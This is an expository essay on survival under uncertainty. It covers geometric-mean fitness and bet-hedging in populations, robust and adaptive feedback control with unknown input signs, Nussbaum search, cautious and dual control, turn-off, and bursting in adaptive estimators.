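Okabe and Yoshimura find larger gaps in two other examples. A cabbage butterfly can lay eggs in a rich habitat where grazing cattle sometimes destroy nearly all of them, or in a poor but safe one. With their numbers, the geometric mean is highest if 62% of the eggs go to the risky habitat, while the ratio is highest at 41%. In the other example, a gambler can repeatedly bet part of his money at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. His money grows fastest if he bets 20% of it each time, but the ratio is highest if he doesn't bet at all.

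In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested how geometric mean growth relates to survival by simulating populations of whole individuals, which can reach zero. Each population starts with 100 members, and its average number of offspring per member varies at random between two values. They found that a strategy with higher geometric mean growth can have a lower chance of survival, and that which of two strategies is more likely to survive can depend on the time span.

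Their clearest example compares a specialist, whose growth factor is 0.6 or 1.0 with equal chance, with a hedger, whose growth factor is 0.8 or 0.79. The hedger has the higher geometric mean, 0.795 compared with 0.775, and is more likely to survive for the first 30 generations. After about 40 generations, the specialist is more likely to survive. Both populations are dying out, and a dying population can last unusually long only if it is lucky. A run of good years lets the specialist maintain its numbers, but the hedger shrinks by about a fifth every generation.

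The reversal matters little in practice. After 40 generations, the hedger's expected population is 0.01 individuals, so at most one population in a hundred can still be alive. Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulated runs to detect the difference, and they call it extremely small. In another of their examples, hedging by splitting offspring between a risky and a stable habitat did improve survival, although the best split depended on the number of generations. They still regard the geometric mean as a useful guideline.

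Small populations are another exception. Okabe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weissman and others, which found that in a population of about 100, the type with the higher geometric mean can be less likely to take over than the other type when the two means differ by only about 0.01.

The strategy most likely to keep a growing lineage alive is more cautious than the one that makes it grow fastest. But a lineage already headed for extinction can improve its chance of survival by gambling. Choosing the safest strategy therefore requires knowing which situation the lineage is in and how long it has to last.

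### A lineage and a single agent

Suppose one of two disasters is about to happen, with equal probability. A drought would kill every seed that has sprouted, and a fungus would kill every seed still in the soil. If 50 of a plant's 100 seeds sprout, its line is certain to survive. A single seed has a 50% chance of survival whether it sprouts, waits, or does one or the other at random.

Whatever the odds, a single agent that chooses at random between two actions is no more likely to survive the choice than if it took the safer one, because its chance of survival is an average of the chances the two actions would give it. A lineage can hedge by randomizing because its members take both actions at once, and the survivors of one can replace the dead of the other.

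An agent can still divide what it owns. A gambler who bets 20% of his money can't lose the other 80% on that bet, which protects him from running out of money but not from a fatal accident. An agent can also keep a margin of safety. Haaland and colleagues describe small birds in winter, which need enough fat to survive the night but are easier for predators to catch when they are heavy. The birds store more fat when temperatures vary more. Haaland and colleagues call this insurance rather than bet-hedging because it improves each bird's own average prospects.

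Hedging also works only if the copies meet different fates, however many there are. If all the seeds in the example germinate in one field, the lineage has a 50% chance of dying out each year. If the plant could scatter them every year over ten fields with independent weather, the chance would be 1 in 1,024, even without dormancy. Okabe and colleagues likewise find that a population survives much better if its members are dispersed and experience different histories. A thousand seeds germinating in a single field would all die in the same bad year, just as identical copies of an AI system might all fail if they shared a flaw.

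Hedging also works only if the losses are tolerable. At the fraction that gives the fastest growth, a plant loses 42% of its seeds in a bad year. An antibiotic may kill nearly every cell in a population of *E. coli*. The bacterial lineage recovers within days, but a hospital could not accept such losses among its patients.

Under these conditions, hedging can protect a lineage from an undetected danger without any member running a dangerous test. In the earlier example of a hidden change that kills after ten periods, a lineage would survive if a few of its members were immune to the change. A lineage therefore doesn't have to explore to survive an unknown risk, but it must already contain a type that can withstand it.

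### When the extremes change

The best amount of hedging depends on how often good years occur, but a lineage inherits the amount that worked in the past. Suppose a plant has evolved where 95% of years are good. The fastest-growing lineage lets about 94% of its seeds germinate and grows threefold a year. If the climate changes so that only 60% of years are good, that lineage shrinks by about 29% a year, while one that let 48% of its seeds germinate would grow by 24% a year. The old lineage still hedges, but too little, and it can adjust only as fast as mutation and selection allow.

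Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, simulated this problem with birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, while floods destroy every affected nest below the water level. Each simulation began with 5,000 birds nesting at random heights between 0 and 1, and the floods always reached 0.4. After 2,000 generations, most populations had settled at one of two heights. Birds nested just above the flood level if floods were frequent and widespread and they bred only once or a few times in their lives. They nested on the ground if floods hit only part of the population or each bird had many chances to breed.

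Biologists class high nesting as conservative bet-hedging, in which every member plays it safe, rather than diversified bet-hedging, in which members differ. Haaland and Botero then changed the floods and followed the populations for another 200 generations. More frequent or more widespread floods did not harm the high nesters, but floods 0.1 higher could wipe them out, because predators and floods had removed nearly all the variation in nest height and almost no bird nested high enough to escape. Higher water made no difference to the ground nesters, since any flood that reached their nests already destroyed them, but more frequent or more widespread floods could drive them extinct.

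Long calm periods were also dangerous. When floods came in only 5% of years but hit the whole population, birds that nested lower lost fewer chicks to predators and took over between floods. By the next flood, there were too few high nests to keep the population going. In these simulations, more frequent or widespread floods reduced extinctions because they kept the low nesters from taking over.

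Populations that kept a mixture of nest heights coped better with all three kinds of change, because some birds already had a suitable habit when the floods changed. Such mixtures lasted in versions of the model where adults lived for many years and floods killed only chicks. A mixture protects a population only within its range of heights, so a flood higher than the highest nest would destroy every nest.

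## Can a fixed robust controller do without exploration?

Control engineers look for one rule that works for every system in a stated set, so the controller doesn't have to identify which one it is controlling. Such a rule would protect a single machine against a range of conditions, much as mixed nest heights protect a bird population against a range of floods.

### One rule for a whole set of systems

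Feedback means choosing each action from measurements of what the system is doing, as a thermostat does. A feedback loop is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Suppose a controller has to hold a quantity *x* at zero, and *x* changes according to *x*(*t*+1) = *ax*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), where the controller chooses *u*. If *a* is 2 and the controller does nothing, any deviation doubles at every step. The rule *u* = −2*x* removes the deviation in one step. If *a* is not exactly 2, the rule leaves (*a* − 2)*x*, so the deviation still shrinks at every step as long as *a* is between 1 and 3. The controller doesn't need to know the exact value of *a*, which may even vary from step to step if it always stays at least some fixed distance from 1 and 3.

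Choosing a rule in this way is called robust control. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, note that it usually requires the true system to lie within a small ball around a known model. The small-gain theorem gives one test of how large that ball may be. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. Engineers split the loop into a known part, including the controller, with gain *g*₁, and an unknown part with gain *g*₂, each feeding its output to the other. The loop is stable if

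*g*₁ × *g*₂ < 1,

because a signal that travels all the way round comes back smaller. Starting from rest, a disturbance of size *w* entering the known part then produces a response no larger than *g*₁*w*/(1 − *g*₁*g*₂).

In the example, a rule *u* = −*kx*, with *k* between 1 and 3, gives the known part a gain of 1/(1 − |2 − *k*|). The unknown part has a gain of |*a* − 2|. With *k* = 2, the known part's gain is 1, so the condition holds if *a* differs from 2 by less than 1. If it differs by at most 0.5, disturbances of up to 1 per step never push *x* beyond 2. With *k* = 1.5, the known part's gain is 2, so the difference must be less than 0.5. The condition can be too strict. A loop with *k* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.8 does not meet it, but is stable because it multiplies *x* by −0.7 at each step.

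While *a* stays in the permitted range, learning its value could make *x* return to zero faster, but stability doesn't depend on it. An experiment would disturb the system without removing any danger. If *a* drifts towards the edge of the range, disturbances take longer to fade, which may give the controller a warning. Under the rule *u* = −2*x*, a deviation of 1 falls below 0.01 in 7 steps if *a* is 2.5, and in 90 steps if *a* is 2.95. A sudden jump to *a* = 4 would give no such warning.

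### An input with an unknown sign

Now suppose the controller knows that *x* doubles at each step without input, but not which way its input pushes *x*: *x*(*t*+1) = 2*x*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*), where *b* is either +1 or −1. The rule *u* = −*kx* multiplies *x* by 2 − *k* if *b* is +1 and by 2 + *k* if *b* is −1. To shrink *x* in both cases, the rule needs |2 − *k*| and |2 + *k*| to be below 1. The first condition requires *k* to be between 1 and 3, and the second requires it to be between −3 and −1, so no linear rule of this form works for both values of *b*.

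One small trial solves the problem. If *x* is 0 and the controller applies an input of 0.01, *x* moves to 0.01 or −0.01, which reveals *b*. With disturbances of up to 0.1 per step, the input would have to be larger than 0.1 to be sure to reveal *b* in one step.

Suppose the controller has learned that *b* is +1 and is holding *x* at 0. Its input *u* is then also 0, so if *b* flips to −1, none of its measurements change. Later, a disturbance pushes *x* to 1. The controller applies *u* = −2 to bring *x* back to 0, but this drives *x* to 4 instead. This reveals the flip, and *u* = 8 then returns *x* to 0.

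An agent that can tolerate *x* = 4 survives on passive information. One that dies at 3 and always corrects in full would have needed to probe between the flip and the disturbance. Alternatively, it could make a smaller correction first. At *x* = 1, an input of −0.1 takes *x* to 1.9 or 2.1, which reveals *b* in time for a full correction. But that first input is itself a probe, and it makes every disturbance last a step longer even when *b* hasn't changed. An agent that dies at 2 can't wait until after the disturbance to probe, because any input leaves *x* at 2 or beyond under one of the two signs of *b*.

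The agent was in danger because the system was quiet. If small disturbances had kept *x* moving, ordinary corrections would soon have revealed the flip. In some learning controllers, quiet periods also let the estimates drift until the system suddenly becomes unstable, which engineers call bursting.

A controller that learns from ordinary operation can also be slow to adapt when the sign of its input flips. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) studies a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a frictionless track whose input sets the acceleration. No linear feedback can stabilise it if the input's sign is unknown. Rantzer's controller compares two models, one for each sign, and acts on the one whose past predictions have the smaller total squared error. In a simulation, it used larger inputs at the start to explore. When the sign flipped at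 step 10, it took longer to adapt than it had at the start, because the data from before the flip still favoured the old sign. UCB-1 was slow to abandon a declining arm for the same reason.

Rantzer proves that this loop magnifies disturbances by a factor of at most 19, so by the small-gain condition it tolerates an unmodelled part with a gain below 1/19. The controller has to learn the sign, but not everything else about the system.

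### Nussbaum's search

In *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983), the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved that a controller can stabilise a simple system without being told the sign of its input's effect. The system changes continuously at the rate *ax* + *bu*, where *a* and *b* are unknown constants and *b* is not zero. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give a version of the controller:

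*u* = *N*(*k*)*x*, where *k* grows at the rate *x*² and *N*(*k*) = *k* sin √*k*.

The variable *k* keeps rising until *x* settles at zero. As *k* rises, *N* swings between positive and negative values, further each time, so the controller pushes in one direction and then the other with increasing force. Once *x* has settled, the controller keeps the setting it has reached.

The proof is short. The rate of change of *x*²/2 is (*a* + *bN*(*k*))*x*², and *x*² is the rate at which *k* grows. If *k* starts at 0 and *x* at *x*₀, it follows that

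*x*²/2 = *x*₀²/2 + *k*(*a* + *bM*(*k*)),

where *M*(*k*) is the average of *N* between 0 and *k*. As *k* grows, this average reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values. If *k* grew forever, the right-hand side would therefore become negative at some point, whatever the sign of *b*. That is impossible because *x*² can't be negative. So *k* stays finite, and *x* dies away.

The search can produce large deviations. Suppose *a* = 1 and *x* starts at 1. If *b* is −1, the controller tries the right direction first, and the formula gives a peak of about 1.5. If *b* is +1, the peak is about 8.4. If *b* then flips to −1 after *x* has settled, the controller pushes hard in the wrong direction, and even a tiny disturbance grows to about 29 before *N* changes sign. An agent that dies when the deviation reaches 10 would survive the first search but not the flip.

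In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a related controller designed for a much wider class of systems. During the search, the output rose from 1 to a peak of 300,000. They also found that a small, persistent measurement error can make a Nussbaum-type controller unstable, because the error keeps adding to *k* and the search never ends.

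Their own method needs more advance knowledge. If the designer can bound the possible systems, a finite list of settings covers them all. The controller tries each setting for a fixed time and moves on if the output isn't shrinking. It switches only a finite number of times, and the deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size.

Another approach is to probe continually. Scheinker and Krstic (2013), in *Minimum-Seeking for CLFs*, propose this because Nussbaum's controllers don't guarantee a limit on early deviations and cope badly when the sign of *b* changes. Their controller adds a fast oscillation to its input and observes how a measure of the deviation responds. Because *b* affects how both the oscillation and the resulting correction move *x*, the average correction is proportional to *b*², which is positive for either sign. Abdelgalil and Poveda (2024), in *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking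 in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions*, report that such controllers withstand persistent changes of sign, and extend the method to systems whose input is sometimes temporarily ineffective.

*Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to systems where overshooting is dangerous, such as a robot working next to a person. It proves that the overshoot can be made as small as desired if the oscillation is fast enough and the strength of the input's effect stays above a known minimum. But the size of the input grows with the square root of the oscillation's frequency, so a real motor could limit how small the overshoot gets.

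Each of these controllers follows a fixed rule that includes exploration. Nussbaum's controller explores only while *x* is away from zero, so it doesn't detect a flip when the system is at rest. The oscillating controllers keep disturbing the system even when nothing has changed.

### A limit on every feedback rule

Xie and Guo asked how much uncertainty the best possible feedback rule could handle in systems of the form *y*(*t*+1) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*+1), where *f* is an unknown function, *u* is the control input, and *w* is bounded noise. They measured the uncertainty by a number *L*. Roughly, when *y* changes by some amount, *f*(*y*) may change by at most *L* times that amount, apart from jumps of limited size. If *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback rule keeps *y* bounded for every such *f*. If *L* is at least that large, every rule fails for some *f*.

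Below the critical value of *L*, the controller can learn *f* fast enough to stop the observations from spreading further and further. Suppose the observations so far span a range of width 2, and the latest one extended that range by 1. To choose its next input, the controller has to predict *f* at the latest point. The nearest earlier observation is 1 away from that point, so the prediction can be wrong by *L*. The controller does best to aim for the middle of the range, which is 1 from either end. If *L* is 3, the next observation can land 2 outside the range, doubling its width to 4, and the width can double again at every later step. If *L* is 2, the next observation can land only 1 outside, the one after that 0.5 outside, and the following one must land inside.

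In general, the width of the range, *R*(*t*), follows *R*(*t*+1) = (*L* + ½)*R*(*t*) − *LR*(*t*−1) in the worst case. For *L* above 1, the range can keep growing forever only if (*L* + ½)² is at least 4*L*, which means *L* must be at least 3/2 + √2.

The limit applies to every rule that chooses its input from past observations, including rules that explore. Exploring can't overcome it because the system can reach unfamiliar states faster than the controller can learn about them. But Xie and Guo prove that the limit rises if the designer already knows that *f* has a certain symmetry.

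A second limit concerns hidden changes. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* gives an exact condition for linear systems that switch at random between modes the controller can't see. If *b* in the unknown-sign example flips with probability *p* at each step and there is constant background noise, the condition is 16*p*(1 − *p*) < 1. The factor is 16 because a full correction in the wrong direction multiplies *x* by 4, and so *x*² by 16. Feedback can therefore keep the average of *x*² bounded if *p* is below about 6.7%, or above 93.3%, when flips are so regular that the controller can count on them. Extra probing would not help here either, because the controller needs to know the next sign, and the noise already lets it work out the last one.

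### Robust yet fragile

Designing a system to withstand expected disturbances can make it more sensitive to unexpected ones. For the first system in this section, the rule *u* = −*kx* works if *a* is between *k* − 1 and *k* + 1. That range always has a width of 2, so choosing *k* = 4 to protect against *a* = 4 leaves the system unprotected at *a* = 2.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle make a broader argument using a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, chosen with known probabilities, and burns any tree there along with every tree connected to it. They add trees one at a time, placing each where it most increases the expected number that survive the fire. This produces dense patches separated by firebreaks, and surviving trees cover more than 90% of the squares on average. A randomly planted forest does much worse, because at high densities a single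 spark can burn most of it.

Firebreaks use up space, so the best design puts most of them where sparks are common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of the model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* and found that the best patch area is proportional to the local density of sparks raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger, so if sparks begin to fall there, each fire burns 100 times as much. One tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Either change can make the designed forest do much worse than usual, but not necessarily worse than a random forest. Neither change affects a random forest much, but its fires are larger to begin with at the same tree density.

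Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router but are very sensitive to software bugs, and in power grids, where a small fault can spread into a huge blackout. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, and Carlson and Doyle call their model "at best remotely connected with forest management". *Complexity and robustness* (2002) claims that highly structured design and fragility inevitably go together.

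Later support comes mostly from other models. Nayak, Salim and colleagues looked for the pattern in three models of the cell cycle and linked the fragile mechanisms they found to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials (*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, 2008). Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues found that networks with linear dynamics can't maximize both efficiency and robustness to changes in their own connections (*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, 2020).

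Newman and colleagues doubt that so much fragility is necessary. In their solution, fires at least 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer, while in data on real forest fires they are only about 10 times rarer. They also attribute the largest fires to the goal of maximising the average number of surviving trees. When they gave large losses extra weight, no fire could destroy the whole forest, and the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to risk. They expect this forest to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and sparks in new places too, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. Yield could fall more in other models.

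A forester can learn that sparks now land in different places by watching where lightning strikes, without lighting any fires. But a tree in a firebreak, much like the flipped sign in a system at rest, makes no difference to the forest until a fire arrives, so someone has to inspect the firebreaks before then.

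## What happens when a learning controller stops probing?

A controller can learn how strongly its input affects the system only by applying some input. If it applies very little for a long time, its estimate of that effect may become unreliable.

An adaptive controller estimates unknown features of a system while controlling it, and bases each input on the latest estimates. Each input therefore has two effects, which *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) calls "directing" and "probing". Feldbaum's dual control takes both into account.

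Sometimes probing is worthless. Suppose a steady wind pushes a drone by an unknown amount at every step. The controller knows its own input and can subtract it from the drone's movement, so it learns the strength of the wind equally fast whatever it does. Corva cites a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse that covers such cases in linear-quadratic problems, where the system is linear and the penalty grows with the square of the deviation and of the input. In these problems, a controller loses nothing by treating its estimates as exact, which engineers call certainty equivalence, if and only if its inputs don't affect how precise those estimates become. The condition fails when the unknown is how strongly the input moves the drone, because larger inputs reveal this more precisely.

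### The cautious rule

Suppose a controller has to hold *y* at zero, and

*y*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*) + noise,

where *u* is the input and the noise has variance 1. The controller's estimate of *b* has mean *m* and variance *P*. The expected square of the next output is then

(*y* + *mu*)² + *Pu*² + 1.

The first term is what would remain if the estimate were exact. The second grows with the input, which is the reason for the caution described earlier. The sum is smallest when

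*u* = −*my*/(*m*² + *P*).

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derive a slightly more general version of this rule, known as cautious control. After the next measurement, the variance of the estimate falls to *P*/(1 + *Pu*²). For *y* = *m* = 1, the table compares the cautious input with the certainty-equivalent input *u* = −*y*/*m*, which applies the full correction.

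| Variance *P* | Cautious input | Expected next *y*², cautious | Expected next *y*², full correction | New variance, cautious | New variance, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 8.3 | 0.9 |

With no input, the expected square would be 2. When *P* is 9, a full correction would make it five times as large, so caution is clearly right for the next step. But the full correction would remove nine-tenths of the variance, while the cautious input would remove only about a twelfth.

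### How caution turns a controller off

If *b* is constant, the small gains in information add up, and the cautious controller gradually corrects more strongly. If *b* drifts, each step also adds variance. At *y* = *m* = 1, the cautious input removes *P*²/(*P*² + 3*P* + 1) of variance per step, always less than 1. If the drift adds 1.5 per step, *P* grows without limit and the input shrinks towards zero. With the same drift, full corrections would hold *P* at about 2.2.

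This is the turn-off phenomenon, which Wittenmark described in a 1971 report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. It is the closest formal example of caution making a system fragile. Each small input is the best choice for the next step, but a series of them leaves the controller unable to act when it needs to. In the lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2026) therefore recommends cautious control when a system's parameters are constant or nearly so, and advises against it when they vary.

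In this example, the cautious controller can remove at most *m*²*y*² of variance per step, so it is most likely to turn off when *y* is already close to its target or when the estimated effect of the input is small.

Turn-off can end, because noise eventually carries *y* far enough from zero that the controller applies a larger input. Suppose *m* is 0.1 and drift adds 0.25 to the variance at every step. The controller then can't reduce its uncertainty until *y* is more than 5 from zero, which takes roughly 30 steps on average if the input is negligible. An agent that dies when *y* is 4 from zero would probably die before reaching that point.

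Certainty equivalence avoids turn-off but can overcorrect. If the estimate *m* is 0.1 but the true value *b* is 1, the full correction is −10*y*, which turns a deviation of 1 into one of −9.

### Controllers that plan to learn

The cautious rule looks only one step ahead, so it places no value on information. A controller that plans two steps ahead can take into account that a larger first input would make the second more accurate. Klenske and Hennig estimated the two-step cost of different first inputs by sampling possible values of *b* and the noise. In their example, the expected cost was lowest at a moderate input on either side of zero.

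Such planning needs far more computation. Klenske and Hennig explain that even for this one-variable system, the expected two-step cost has no exact formula, and Ritschel notes that the computing effort rises drastically with the number of steps and unknowns. Drift makes the calculation harder still. In *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999) regard approximation as unavoidable for systems with drifting parameters, and find that a good approximation has to consider how the parameters may change in future.

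The approximations that Ritschel describes start from the cautious controller. A designer can set a minimum size for the input, cap the uncertainty, add a test signal, or reward the controller for information. In the example, a reward of λ*Pu*² changes the rule to

*u* = −*my*/(*m*² + (1 − λ)*P*).

Setting λ = 0 gives the cautious rule, and λ = 1 gives certainty equivalence. When λ is above 1, uncertainty makes the controller apply a stronger input. At *y* = *m* = 1 and *P* = 9, a λ of 1.05 gives an input of about −1.8. The input grows without limit as *P* approaches 20, so the designer has to cap it. When *y* is 0, the formula sets the input to zero, so this reward would not help the controller detect a flipped sign in a system at rest.

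How much a dual controller gains depends on what ordinary control already reveals. In Cervin's *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1998), an approximate dual controller performed much better than either the cautious or the certainty-equivalent one on a system like the one above with a changing *b*. In *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019), by contrast, a controller that knew every parameter finished a production batch in 9.25 hours and an adaptive controller that did not probe took 9.27, so probing could have saved about a minute at most.

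### Quiet periods and bursts

Even a controller that ignores its uncertainty may get too little information, because successful control keeps a system's signals nearly constant. Engineers call signals persistently exciting if they stay varied enough to identify all the unknown parameters. More exactly, the signals must vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction over every time window of some fixed length.

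Without enough excitation, small disturbances can dominate the estimates, which drift until the system bursts into wide swings. These swings supply the missing information, so the estimates recover, the system goes quiet, and the drift begins again. Anderson described the problem in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and recommended input signals that contain many frequencies.

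España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analyse one of the simplest systems that bursts:

*y*(*t*+1) = *ay*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *d*.

The controller isn't given the value of *a*, and its model omits the constant disturbance *d*, which could come from a misaligned actuator. It applies *u* = −θ*y* + *r*, where θ is its estimate of *a* and *r* is the target. The output then follows *y*(*t*+1) = −ψ*y*(*t*) + *r* + *d*, where ψ = θ − *a* is the estimation error. With θ held fixed, the loop is stable only if ψ is between −1 and 1. After each step, the controller adds *y*(*t*)(*y*(*t*+1) − *r*)/(1 + *y*(*t*)²) to θ.

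Suppose the target is 0, *d* is 0.1, and the estimate starts out exactly right. The output settles at about 0.1. The model has no disturbance term, so the update rule raises θ as if a larger *a* had caused this small positive output. As ψ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so control seems to improve while the loop approaches instability. The drift takes about 230 steps, or about 23,000 if *d* is 0.01.

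If nothing else disturbs the system, ψ can pass 1 without visible effect, because an unstable loop only magnifies deviations that already exist. Suppose ψ reaches 1.5 and a small jolt then raises the output from 0.04 to 0.1. The output then alternates between positive and negative values, and six steps later it reaches 0.58, nearly six times its value just after the jolt. These swings give the controller evidence that θ is too high. Ten steps after the jolt, ψ is down to 0.46 and the loop is stable again, but ψ drifts back to 1 in only about 160 more steps.

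España and Praly point out that a lack of excitation does not fully explain the bursts. The excitation must also be strong relative to the disturbance. With only one unknown parameter, any constant target *r* other than zero is persistently exciting. The output can then settle exactly on the target, with the error ψ equal to *d*/*r*, but this state is stable only if the target is larger than the disturbance. With *d* at 0.1, a target of 0.2 leaves a harmless error of 0.5. A target of 0.05 would require an error of 2, so the system never settles there and may burst even though the target is persistently exciting.

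Tsakalis (1997) shows in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that, for a wide class of estimation methods, an arbitrarily small disturbance can drive the estimates to any value the designer permits if the signals can fall quiet. In the worst case, the resulting burst is about as large as the signal multiplied by the greatest possible error in the estimates. A smaller disturbance lengthens the quiet period but hardly reduces the burst.

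In one of Tsakalis's simulations, the output *y* changes at a rate equal to the input plus a disturbance. For 85 time units, the target barely moves and a disturbance of −5*y* pulls the output towards zero. The controller learns to push the output away from zero with an input of about 4*y*, which produces the response its designer wants. Then the disturbance stops and the target jumps to 1. Nothing now opposes the learned push, so it drives the output away exponentially until the controller corrects its estimates using new data. This burst recurs in every cycle.

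Noise can also cause bursts. Adaptation feeds measurement noise into the controller's settings, so the strength of the feedback fluctuates. Åström shows in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* that even a simple system that tends to return to zero can then make rare, very large excursions. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of the output is infinite, so an observer can learn little from a long quiet record about the worst future excursion.

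### When the test signal does the damage

An adaptive controller that keeps probing faces another risk, because the test signal can itself make it unstable. Controllers use simplified models that usually leave out a system's fastest movements. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a system that responded slowly, as its controller's model assumed, but also had fast, heavily damped dynamics that the model left out. At 16.1 radians per unit of time, the simulated system lags half a cycle behind its input, so it moves down when the input goes up, while the simplified model never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle.

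When the target oscillated at that frequency with an amplitude of 1.85, the controller's settings grew steadily and the loop became unstable. At half the frequency and a slightly larger amplitude, the simulation showed no instability. To be safe and effective, a test signal therefore has to excite the system at frequencies where the model is accurate, however small or varied the signal is.

Stopping the test signal did not solve the problem either. With a constant target and a disturbance of amplitude 0.5, the output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's settings drifted until the loop became unstable. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's amplitude, as in España and Praly's system. The only way Rohrs and colleagues found to stop such drift was to add probing signals much stronger than the disturbance. But they warn that excitation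 is not "a panacea" and recommend that adaptive controllers have a backup controller known to be stable.

### Remedies that do not probe all the time

A dead zone stops the estimates from changing while the error is small enough to be caused by disturbances alone. In España and Praly's system, a dead zone reliably prevents the estimate from drifting into the unstable range only if it covers errors up to the combined size of the target and the disturbance. In the example with a target of zero, that is 0.1. The designer therefore has to know how large disturbances can get. A dead zone can also preserve wrong estimates. In Tsakalis's simulation, it greatly reduced the bursts, but the output then missed its target by nearly 2 when the target was large.

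Leakage pulls each estimate slightly towards a default value at every step. In the example, a 1% pull would hold ψ at about 0.47 if the default were correct. If the default exceeded the true value of *a* by more than 0.75, the pull itself would move the estimate into the unstable range.

A designer can also put fixed limits on the estimates. If *a* is known to within 0.45, limits at the ends of that range keep ψ below 0.9 and the loop stable. But a fixed controller set to the middle of the range would be stable too, so the controller doesn't need to adapt when the limits are tight enough to rule out bursts here. With wider limits, the controller can handle more systems but may burst.

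Tsakalis therefore tested limits that tighten with experience. The controller rules out every parameter value inconsistent with its measurements and a known bound on the disturbance. In his simulation, this kept later bursts small without the large tracking error that the dead zone caused. But the controller learned much of what it needed from the first burst, so the method would not help an agent that the first burst destroys.

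Even with these remedies, the controller can't detect a change in a system at rest. The guarantees for dead zones and learned limits hold only when the parameters are constant. Tsakalis notes that if the real parameters change while the signals are quiet, the estimator is "blind" to the change, and the next large signal causes a burst. The learned limits may also exclude the new correct values.

A controller can instead probe only when it lacks information. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström suggests monitoring how much excitation the signals contain. If there is too little, the controller can either add a perturbation or stop adapting. Stopping protects the existing estimates, but the controller needs the perturbation to check whether they are still right.

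*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a rule of this kind from a worst-case analysis. The controller knows how the system moves by itself but not the strength or sign of its input's effect. Until it has enough data, it may add randomness to its input. After that, it acts as if its estimates were exact. The paper proves a limit on how far any pattern of disturbances can drive the system, averaged over the controller's random choices.

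Rantzer simulated a system with two variables, in which deviations in one direction grow by 10% each step and deviations in another halve. The initial deviation was close to the direction that shrinks, and the controller applied no input for the first three steps because learning was not yet worth disturbing the system. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the input's effect. The guarantee assumes that this effect is constant, so it does not cover cases where the effect later changes sign.

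### How much noise is enough?

In linear-quadratic control with unknown dynamics, simple random noise is enough for nearly optimal learning. Suppose *y*(*t*+1) = *ay*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*) + noise, where *a* and *b* are unknown. A controller that always uses *u* = −*ky* learns only the combination *a* − *bk*, however long it runs. If *k* is 0.62, it can't distinguish *a* = *b* = 1 from *a* = 1.62, *b* = 2 unless it adds random variation to the input. The difference matters because, if the objective weights deviations and inputs equally, the best *k* is about 0.62 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second.

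Noise of variance *s*² adds regret proportional to *s*² per step. Estimation errors also add regret, which is proportional to the squared error near the best rule. That squared error is roughly one divided by the total noise variance added so far. If *s*² shrinks as 1/√*t*, the total variance is about √*t* after *t* steps, so both sources add regret of order 1/√*t* per step, or √*T* over *T* steps. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in general, and that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves it, up to logarithmic factors.

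The result concerns cost and assumes that the learner starts with a controller that already stabilises the system. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, warn that certainty equivalence may fail to stabilise a system when the uncertainty is large. Their controller stabilises every system in its plausible set and focuses its exploration on the parameters that matter most for control. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that this kind of targeted exploration seems to do better than random noise.

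In a changing system, the controller can't let the noise fade away. By the same reasoning, if the parameters change every *L* steps, the loss per step is about *s*² + 1/(*s*²*L*), which is smallest when *s*² is 1/√*L*. Ignoring constant factors, the controller then loses about 0.02 per step if *L* is 10,000, and 0.2 if *L* is 100, for as long as it runs.

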